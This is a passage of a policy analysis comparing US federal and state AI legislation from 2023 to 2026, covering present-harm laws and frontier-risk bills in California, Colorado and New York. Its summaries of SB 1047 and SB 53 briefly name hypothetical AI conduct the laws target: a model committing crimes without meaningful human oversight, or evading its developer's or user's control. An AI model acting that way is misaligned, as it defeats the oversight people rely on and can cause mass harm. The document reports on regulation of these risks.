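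Amodei also argued that the two concerns support each other. He called compulsory testing a scaffolding for many kinds of concern, because a government that starts by testing for one danger can later test for others. This is plausible, but nothing guarantees the later tests. In Europe, the code of practice initially included discrimination on its compulsory list but later dropped it.

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both present-harm and catastrophic-risk provisions. In June 2023 they introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms, so that people harmed by AI could sue. Their outline for a broader law, published that September, added licences for developers of advanced models and kept the right to sue over breaches of privacy and civil rights. Congress enacted none of these proposals before its term ended in January 2025.

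### Nine closed forums and an open disagreement

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators. One of those colleagues, Martin Heinrich, had hosted in his office a fellow from a programme that Open Philanthropy funded. If funders of research on AI risk had captured the agenda, we would expect to see it in the choice of subjects. The post *AI Insight Forum testimonies* lists the subjects.

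| Date in 2023 | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Introduction | General |
| 24 October | Innovation | Research and growth |
| 1 November | Workforce | Present harms |
| 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | Present harms |
| 8 November | Democracy and elections | Present harms |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | Present harms |
| 29 November | Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | Present harms |
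| 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | Frontier risks |
| 6 December | National security | Defence and competition |

Five forums dealt mainly with present harms and one, the eighth, with catastrophe. The guest lists were also mixed. Axios' *Inside Schumer's workforce, high-impact AI forums* (2023) names speakers from five labour organisations at the workforce session, including nurses' and hotel workers' unions. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reports that the "doomsday" session included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as well as the trade-union federation AFL-CIO and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer described that session's subject as long-term risks.

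Omaar (2023), a guest at that session and an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, objected in her written statement to how people talked about the risk, including the phrase "God-like AI". She compared the fear with earlier worries that CERN's particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and wrote that "dogmatic narratives should not drown out pragmatic discussions". She still told senators to take the possibility seriously, because they could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute that would define human-level AI, test for signs of it and prepare a plan for its arrival.

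Omaar's complaint resembles the critics', but she wanted a calmer discussion of advanced AI and did not ask senators in her statement to put discrimination or fraud first. Her statement is public, but the senators' replies are not, because the forums were closed.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argued directly for putting present harms first at a hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 November 2023, the same day as the forums on elections and privacy. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (Vallor, 2023), she said the harms of AI were "not theoretical" and included false arrests, lost jobs and the separation of children from innocent families. She said several AI companies had cut or closed their ethics teams in 2022 and 2023, and some had then rebranded such work as "AI safety" and sought public and charitable money to study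 the dangers of future models. Many of their leaders, she added, warned that regulation would get in the way of protecting everyone from what she called "the AI bogeyman".

This charge is more precise than the claim that talk of extinction is distracting. It is that companies use a future danger to avoid duties over their existing products, while the tools for auditing those products go unused. But Vallor put most of the blame on decades of political failure to give companies proper incentives, rather than on the companies or fear of extinction. That failure began long before the extinction debate. She also welcomed Biden's executive order of the previous week, which contained both catastrophic-risk and present-harm provisions, though she found its enforcement weak.

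The committee's chair, Gary Peters, proposed some of what Vallor wanted. In June 2024 he and the Republican Thom Tillis introduced a bill that would have made federal agencies assess the risks of AI systems before buying or using them. His committee approved it, but the full Senate did not pass it. The bill shows that Peters was still working on present harms after the "doomsday" forum, though Vallor's testimony may not have been the reason.

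### The Senate roadmap and the House task force report

The forums led to a nonbinding 31-page roadmap, which the Senate AI Working Group (Schumer and his three colleagues) released in May 2024. It lists the eighth forum under a milder title, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published a longer report, also nonbinding, with 89 recommendations.

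| Subject | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | House task force report, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Apply civil-rights law to AI and look for gaps in it | Separate chapter on civil rights; human oversight of highly consequential decisions |
| Privacy | Support for a comprehensive federal privacy law | Separate chapter; privacy laws should be general and technology-neutral |
| Work | Training, and consultation with workers and unions | Training and education |
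| Deepfakes and fraud | Watermarks for election content; laws on AI-made child abuse images and on the use of people's likenesses | Technical standards for authenticating content; tools for victims |
| Frontier risks | A framework for deciding when to require tests before release; study of the risks of human-level AI | Assessment of weapons threats and monitoring of open models; no chapter on loss of control |

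The Senate and House reports both kept present-harm items. The House report came seven months later but gave less space to frontier-risk items. If concern about catastrophe had been growing at the expense of present harms, the later report would more likely have given those items more space.

Listing an item in the roadmap committed Congress to little, however, because the senators mostly asked committees to "consider" legislation. Their most concrete request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. Civil-society groups, including the AI Now Institute, replied with a "shadow report" that called for enforceable rules on present harms. Their complaint fits Leach's finding about the promise of benefits better than it fits the claim that concern about extinction displaced present harms, because the roadmap's frontier-risk items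 were just as tentative as those on discrimination.

In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress did not pass a comprehensive privacy law that year, or a law requiring developers to test frontier models. A present-harm provision passed while the frontier-risk proposals did not, but it was narrow and had support from both parties and from large technology companies. Its passage is weak evidence of whether Congress would pass a rule on biased hiring software, which would impose costs on many more employers.

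### Chatbots, China and the states in 2025

In May 2023, Marcus told senators about a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a user's suicide, and another that had advised a supposed 13-year-old on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee, by then chaired by Hawley, did not hold a hearing devoted to chatbots and young people until 16 September 2025.

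The witness list differed sharply from that of July 2023. Three parents testified, two of whom had lost teenage sons to suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Matthew Raine described how his son Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about ending his life. The other witnesses were a psychologist and a representative of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. No AI company testified. The parents could describe specific harm that a product had done to their children, which no witness on loss of control could have done in 2023.

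Child safety was on the agenda during the long wait, which suggests that the delay was not due to crowding out. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media, by 91 votes to 3, but the House let it die without a vote. In the weeks after the chatbot hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal acted on both kinds of danger, introducing one bill to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control and another to ban AI companions for minors.

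On 17 September a House subcommittee discussed jobs, privacy, bias, scams and national security in one session, according to the CADE Project's *US lawmakers debate promise and risks of artificial intelligence*. The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) counts four more AI hearings in the week of 22 September. At one of them, three witnesses invited by Republicans argued for *preemption*, the use of federal law to override state laws. One option before the House members was to override state rules on frontier models and on algorithmic bias together. Supporters of preemption objected to both kinds of rule, so both could be at risk without one displacing the other.

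Rivalry with China had also grown since the hearings that Leach studied. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), written by a witness at three hearings, calls the race with China "the dominant congressional concern" on AI. R Street is a free-market think tank that favours preemption, so it has reason to stress the race, but the administration said much the same. Hearings sometimes covered other concerns too. At a House hearing with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, an observer quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* heard competition with China, loss of control and mass unemployment discussed as connected problems.

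### April 2026: deepfakes and destruction in one room

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". A news report that Rep. Dave Min's office reprinted, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), describes members raising several concerns. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked whether the law should bar AI systems from making pornographic images from someone's likeness. The Take It Down Act covered publishing such images but not making them. Yassamin Ansari brought up energy use and the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

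Many members also worried about Anthropic's announcement that only selected customers could use its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

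By this account, the roundtable covered both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, and the members who raised catastrophe did not argue for less attention to other issues. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put "common sense guardrails" in place at all.

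## California's frontier bills and the harm bills beside them

While Congress held hearings, California's legislature passed dozens of AI laws. The same members voted on bills about frontier models and bills about deepfakes, chatbots and management software, and every bill they passed went to Governor Gavin Newsom. If the frontier bills crowded out the others, that should be easier to detect in California than where separate bodies handle the two kinds, because both competed for the same committee time and for his signature.

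In 2024 Newsom signed many present-harm bills and vetoed the frontier bill. In 2025 he signed a frontier bill, while three of the most ambitious present-harm bills failed. In 2026 bills of both kinds became law. In the table, AB bills began in the state Assembly and SB bills began in the Senate.

| Year | Bill | Subject | Outcome | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Vetoed | Targets only the largest models, whatever their use |
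| 2024 | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Election deepfakes | Signed | Threats to the democratic process |
| 2024 | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Digital copies of performers | Signed | Protection of entertainment workers |
| 2024 | AB 2013 | Disclosure of training data | Signed | Transparency |
| 2024 | AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decisions | Stalled | Amendments had limited it to employment |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Signed | Balance between safety and growth |
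| 2025 | SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Signed | Child safety |
| 2025 | AB 1064 | Children's access to chatbots | Vetoed | Might amount to a ban for minors |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Management by algorithm | Vetoed | Notice rules too broad |
| 2025 | AB 1018 | Discrimination by automated decisions | Paused | More talks with opponents and the governor |
| 2026 | SB 813, AB 1405 | Independent assessment of AI | Signed | Standards for outside assessors |
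| 2026 | AB 1864 | Screening of gene-synthesis orders | Signed | Keeping biological tools out of the wrong hands |
| 2026 | SB 1119 | Child safety on companion chatbots | Signed | Child safety |
| 2026 | SB 947, AB 1331, AB 1883 | Dismissal and surveillance at work | Signed | Human oversight and workers' privacy |
| 2026 | AB 1018 | Notice and appeal for automated decisions | No final vote | None in the bill's record |

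### 2024: one veto and 17 signatures

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of those models modified with at least 3 × 10^25 operations of extra training at a cost of over $10 million. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

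SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that they would have had to send the plan to the attorney general and be able to turn their models off. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, describes most of this as a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. But the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a much stronger requirement than disclosure.

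Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. And he worried about innovation in California, which by his count is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

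In the same message he cited "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" he had signed in the previous 30 days. IRIS, a European newsletter on media law, gives the number as 17 and says they mainly concerned deepfakes and digital likenesses. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, AB 2839 restricted their distribution near elections, and AB 2355 required labels on political advertisements made with AI. AB 2602 voids vague contract clauses that let a studio replace a performer with a digital copy, and AB 1836 requires consent for digital copies of dead performers. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

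In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the three election laws: AB 2655, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post, and AB 2839, because it violated freedom of speech. California lost these two present-harm provisions for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

Newsom presented the present-harm bills as a better way to regulate, the reverse of the legislative focus on future AI that Swoboda and colleagues examined. But one bill that took the approach implied by his objections never reached him. AB 2930 would originally have regulated automated systems wherever they made important decisions about people. It stalled in the Senate a month before the veto, after amendments had limited it to employment.

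### SB 53 and the chatbot law

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, some months before New York adopted a frontier law of its own. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident has to involve one of three things:

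- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

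California's frontier-risk provisions were much weaker by the time they became law in SB 53. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million to train. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, however expensive the model.

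Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. For users they know to be minors, operators must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Newsom signed other present-harm bills that autumn, including one that strengthened victims' rights against people who help spread sexual deepfakes.

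### Why AB 1018 failed

AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was the most far-reaching of the failed bills and took its principles from the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The non-profit news organisation CalMatters (2025) reports that the bill would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when automated systems helped make important decisions about them, for example on jobs, housing, loans or health care. People could then have corrected errors and appealed. Developers would have had to test for bias, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

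The timing appears to support the claim that catastrophic-risk provisions crowded out present-harm ones. Bauer-Kahan announced on Friday 12 September 2025 that she was holding AB 1018 over until 2026. Early the next morning, the Senate gave SB 53 final approval. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had AB 1018 moved to the inactive file that same day, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who has audited algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters it was disappointing that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time".

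But Wiener's request was probably a formality. A member of the Assembly cannot make motions on the Senate floor, so a senator had to carry out Bauer-Kahan's decision. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) records that Wiener had voted for the bill in committee that July. Some campaigners also supported both kinds of bill. Economic Security California Action, which issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) with Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, was also a registered supporter of AB 1018. Raji compared the delay with corporate pressure she had seen while helping with a state report on generative AI, and did not say that SB 53 had taken AB 1018's place.

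People who worked on the bill gave other reasons for the pause. *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, attributes it to further work with interested groups and talks with the governor's office. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the bill had drawn more lobbyists trying to kill it in the Senate that week than any other AI bill she had seen. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the industry's concerns helped stop it.

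More than 70 organisations opposed AB 1018, many of them not technology companies. The committee analysis reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 1018* lists insurers, bankers, hospitals and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests. The bill could have given all of them new duties, because so many kinds of organisation use software to score people. SB 53, by contrast, affects a handful of developers, one of which, Anthropic, had endorsed it.

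The estimated public cost of AB 1018 was another obstacle, since a large estimate can stop a bill whether or not it is right. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year. Legislative staff put the cost to state and local bodies in the hundreds of millions. These figures are hard to reconcile with a report that May from the state's technology department, which had found no high-risk automated systems in any state agency. Bauer-Kahan said the estimates surprised her.

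A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also objected on principle. It wrote that discrimination by software is already illegal, and that heavy requirements would push businesses back to human decisions, which may be just as biased. The coalition had a point about the law, but a woman who does not know that software rejected her rental application can hardly sue over it. Raji valued the bill's disclosure rules for this reason. Neither the coalition's letter nor Bauer-Kahan's announcement mentions SB 53.

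The bill's history is better evidence than anyone's statements. Bauer-Kahan's first version, AB 331, died in an Assembly committee in May 2023, nine months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Her second version stalled in 2024, when the legislature passed a frontier bill and Newsom vetoed it. Her third stalled in 2025, when he signed one. Rules on automated decisions failed in all three years, so the fate of the frontier bill made no visible difference to them.

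A late amendment to AB 1018 looks more like crowding out. In the weeks before the pause, lawmakers exempted generative AI models, which could have spared the major AI companies just as SB 53 was about to give them different duties. If lawmakers added the exemption because they thought SB 53 would deal with those companies, this was a small case of crowding out. But CalMatters does not report that they reasoned this way, and it points out that the exemption could also have protected state agencies' own pilot projects.

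Newsom vetoed the other two bills. SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act," would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems on them. Newsom called the notice requirement too broad and wanted to first see how the state privacy agency's new rules worked. Those rules cover automated decisions about jobs and loans, though the agency had narrowed them earlier that year after businesses and Newsom complained. AB 1064, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behavior. Newsom thought it might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether. He objected to how much both bills would restrict, and he did not present SB 53 as a substitute for either.

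### What came back in 2026

Present-harm bills did better than ever in the 2026 session, even though SB 53 was in force throughout and alarm about frontier models was much greater than a year before. They should have done badly if a frontier law used up lawmakers' willingness to regulate AI. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on a list that unions had pressed him to sign.

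The best known is SB 947, McNerney's new version of the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check its output against other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation, and the worker must get written notice. To get the bill this far, McNerney had to remove the advance notice to which Newsom had objected and protections for gig workers that Uber and Lyft had opposed (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*).

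McNerney had already removed a ban on predicting workers' emotional states or using their neural data from SB 7 in September 2025. Much of that ban returned a year later in AB 1883. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect neural data unless the purpose is safety (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). AB 1331, which would have limited surveillance in locker rooms, lactation rooms and break rooms, also failed in 2025. The version that passed in 2026 covers only bathrooms.

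Some California bills also addressed job loss. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a law requiring employers to disclose when an AI system causes mass layoffs. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Newsom had earlier signed a bill to stop administrators replacing California State University's teaching staff with AI. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) lists SB 947 and AB 1883 as victories for digital rights.

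Johnson's account suggests a political reason for the change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and may run for president, and union leaders had told him that the bills would affect their support. The two union bills he vetoed concerned health-care workers. But on the same day he signed AB 1979, which stops health-care providers from replacing a professional's clinical judgement with AI, and a law requiring developers of clinical software to make reasonable efforts to reduce bias. The second law applies to health care a small part of what AB 1018 would have applied to many industries.

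AB 1018 returned in August 2026 in a form that *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a note from the Orange County business group OCBC, calls substantially narrower. Earlier versions had included independent audits, a right to opt out and assessments of bias. By 28 August the bill required developers only to supply instructions for proper use, though people who suffered an adverse decision would still have received an explanation and a chance to appeal. On 30 August, the day before the session ended, the Senate moved the bill to the last stage before a floor vote, and the record shows nothing after that. No reasons are on record, so the frontier bills cannot be ruled out as a cause this time, although AB 1018 had already been narrowed under opposition that predates them.

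The 2026 frontier-risk provisions were modest. SB 813 and AB 1405 set up a system for independent organisations to evaluate AI for safety, with standards and a state registry for auditors. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) presents them as a joint effort. McNerney wrote SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, so the two lawmakers with the most work on automated decisions also spent time on general AI safety. That could have taken some of Bauer-Kahan's attention from AB 1018. McNerney still got both SB 813 and SB 947 signed, and registered auditors could check software for bias as well as for catastrophic risks. AB 1864, the year's other provision on severe harm, requires gene-synthesis companies to verify their customers and screen what they send out, but places no duty on AI developers.

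Newsom also ordered the state to consult experts on further oversight of AI. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on 30 September he left open the possibility of calling lawmakers back for a special session on the subject.

### Who can take a company to court

SB 53 has a larger fixed fine than California's main present-harm laws, but fewer people can use it.

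| Law | Who can bring a case | Largest fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier models | The attorney general; protected employees may sue over retaliation | $1 million per violation |
| SB 243, companion chatbots | Anyone whom a violation injures | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if higher |
| AB 1836, dead performers | Holders of the performer's rights | $10,000, or actual losses if higher |
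| AB 2602, living performers | Performers, who can challenge the contract clause | None |
| AB 621 of 2025, sexual deepfakes | Victims and public lawyers | $250,000 for victims in malicious cases |

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 when a frontier developer ignores its own safety framework. Under SB 243, the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot can sue for its full losses without waiting for an official. The law also sets a fixed sum of $1,000 per violation, so a thousand injured users with one violation each would be owed $1 million.

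SB 1119 strengthens SB 243 by requiring operators to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to independent child-safety audits, a stronger requirement than anything SB 53 imposes on a frontier developer. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it is the only bill in the year's AI and privacy package that lets individuals sue.

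The workplace laws are weaker in this respect. WilmerHale reports that state agencies or the attorney general enforce all the others, so a worker dismissed by software in breach of SB 947 will depend on the state to enforce the Act. AB 1018, which did not pass, also relied on public lawyers, so a rejected tenant could have appealed to the landlord but not sued under the bill.

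## Colorado, New York and the run of state bills

Colorado passed the country's first broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and repealed most of it in 2026, without ever enacting a frontier-risk provision. It is therefore an example of what happens to a discrimination law where no frontier law exists. California can't provide that example because its lawmakers handled both kinds of rule in the same years. New York passed a frontier law in 2025, along with several narrow laws on present harms.

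### Colorado's 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in May 2024. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Its definition of discrimination included unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment, so a company could breach the duty without intending to discriminate.

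A company that took certain steps would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, although the attorney general could have rebutted the presumption. A large letting agency that screened tenants with software, for example, would have needed a programme for managing the risk of discrimination, and an assessment of the software every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. It would have had to tell applicants about the software beforehand, give rejected applicants the main reasons, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. If it found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The software's maker would have had to tell the agency how it had tested the software for bias.

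Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A breach counted as a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado's courts can impose penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### What the 2026 session removed

The 2024 duties were to begin in February 2026. Legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the whole law from 1 January 2027, so the 2024 duties never applied.

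| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk programme and yearly assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Compulsory | Compulsory, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons and the system's part in them | The system's role, within 30 days; more detail on request |
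| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Areas covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Chance to correct a breach before the attorney general sues | None guaranteed | 60 days where correction is possible, until 2030 |

Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), a law firm's comparison, likewise describes the new law as narrower and lists the duty of care among the requirements removed. The letting agency will still have to tell a rejected applicant that software played a part, but it won't have to check whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones.

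A few provisions are better than before. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines meaningful human review fairly carefully. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and may not simply default to its output. The law also divides fault between developers and deployers when somebody sues under existing discrimination law, which could help a tenant whose landlord blames the software company.

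The 2026 law severely cuts the 2024 text, but it is a gain over what people in Colorado could actually use in 2025.

### Who pressed for the change

Business groups wanted a weaker law from the start, and Governor Polis shared their worries. He signed the 2024 law with "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). He later supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, as Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society reports in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025).

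At the special session of August 2025, two bills competed to replace Colorado's 2024 AI law. Industry backed one that would have delayed and weakened the law. Consumer groups backed the AI Sunshine Act, by Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law. His bill kept protection against discrimination but eased the burden on businesses and state agencies. It failed because of a dispute over developers' responsibility for what their systems do. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* quotes Rodriguez as saying that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". He reduced his bill to one that only postponed the 2024 law.

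Polis then convened a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reports that SB 26-189 was almost identical to the draft the group published in March 2026, apart from tighter limits on the chance to correct breaches. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, one of the consumer advocates in the group, told senators that every side had made concessions. Rodriguez sponsored the new bill but complained that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He blamed technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's opposition to regulating AI. The Senate approved the bill by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The House had passed the stronger law in 2024 by only 41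 to 22.

Federal pressure came late. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado. The Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. According to *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, by the law firm McDermott, the department objected, among other things, that the discrimination rules forced companies to take race and sex into account. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that halted enforcement.

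Neither lawsuit could have shaped the contents of the new law, because the working group published its draft before either was filed. Trump's order came before the draft and may have influenced it. But LexBlog points out that the effort to amend the original law began before the order, since Polis invited revisions when he signed that law in 2024.

Opponents cited innovation, cost, jobs, liability and free speech. xAI develops frontier models, but its complaint concerned its constitutional rights and the burden of the law, and did not argue that other dangers were more important. Business opposition, a sympathetic governor and a hostile federal government were enough to remove the core of a discrimination law, even though no frontier-risk provision was competing to replace it. This makes it harder to infer from timing alone that catastrophic-risk provisions crowded out present-harm provisions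 in other states.

Colorado also continued to legislate on present harms. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, lists new laws that year on chatbots used by children, AI in psychotherapy and health insurers' use of AI to review treatment, but no bill on frontier models. Polis vetoed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, and three bills to restrict police access to data failed. DU-CAID lists three earlier Colorado laws on deepfakes, which cover harassment, political advertising and intimate images.

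In October 2026 the attorney general's department issued draft rules for the replacement law and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. In late November the starting date was still 1 January, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

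### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Their developers had to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

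Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had first proposed a complete rewrite, and legislative leaders won back some of what her version removed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

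The final Act closely follows California's SB 53, including its revenue threshold and its requirement that developers publish risk frameworks. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) reports that developers must also file disclosures. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the department can write further rules. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. But it dropped the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

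New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement law, and lawmakers narrowed both in much the same way. Colorado's lawmakers dropped the duty to prevent discrimination but kept the requirements for notices and explanations, while New York's dropped the ban on dangerous releases but kept the requirements for published plans and incident reports. In both states, companies resisted responsibility for results more successfully than disclosure. Oduro noted in 2025 that opponents used the same warning about "stifling innovation" against bills on discrimination and catastrophic harm.

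### New York's present-harm laws

While the RAISE Act went through the legislature and the governor's office, New York also enacted several present-harm provisions:

- A law of May 2025 on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and must remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. It took effect that November.
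- Another law of May 2025, which requires businesses to say when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price.
- A law of October 2025 that stops landlords from using software to coordinate rents.
- Two laws of December 2025 on synthetic performers. One requires advertisers to disclose them, and the other requires consent for digital copies of dead performers.

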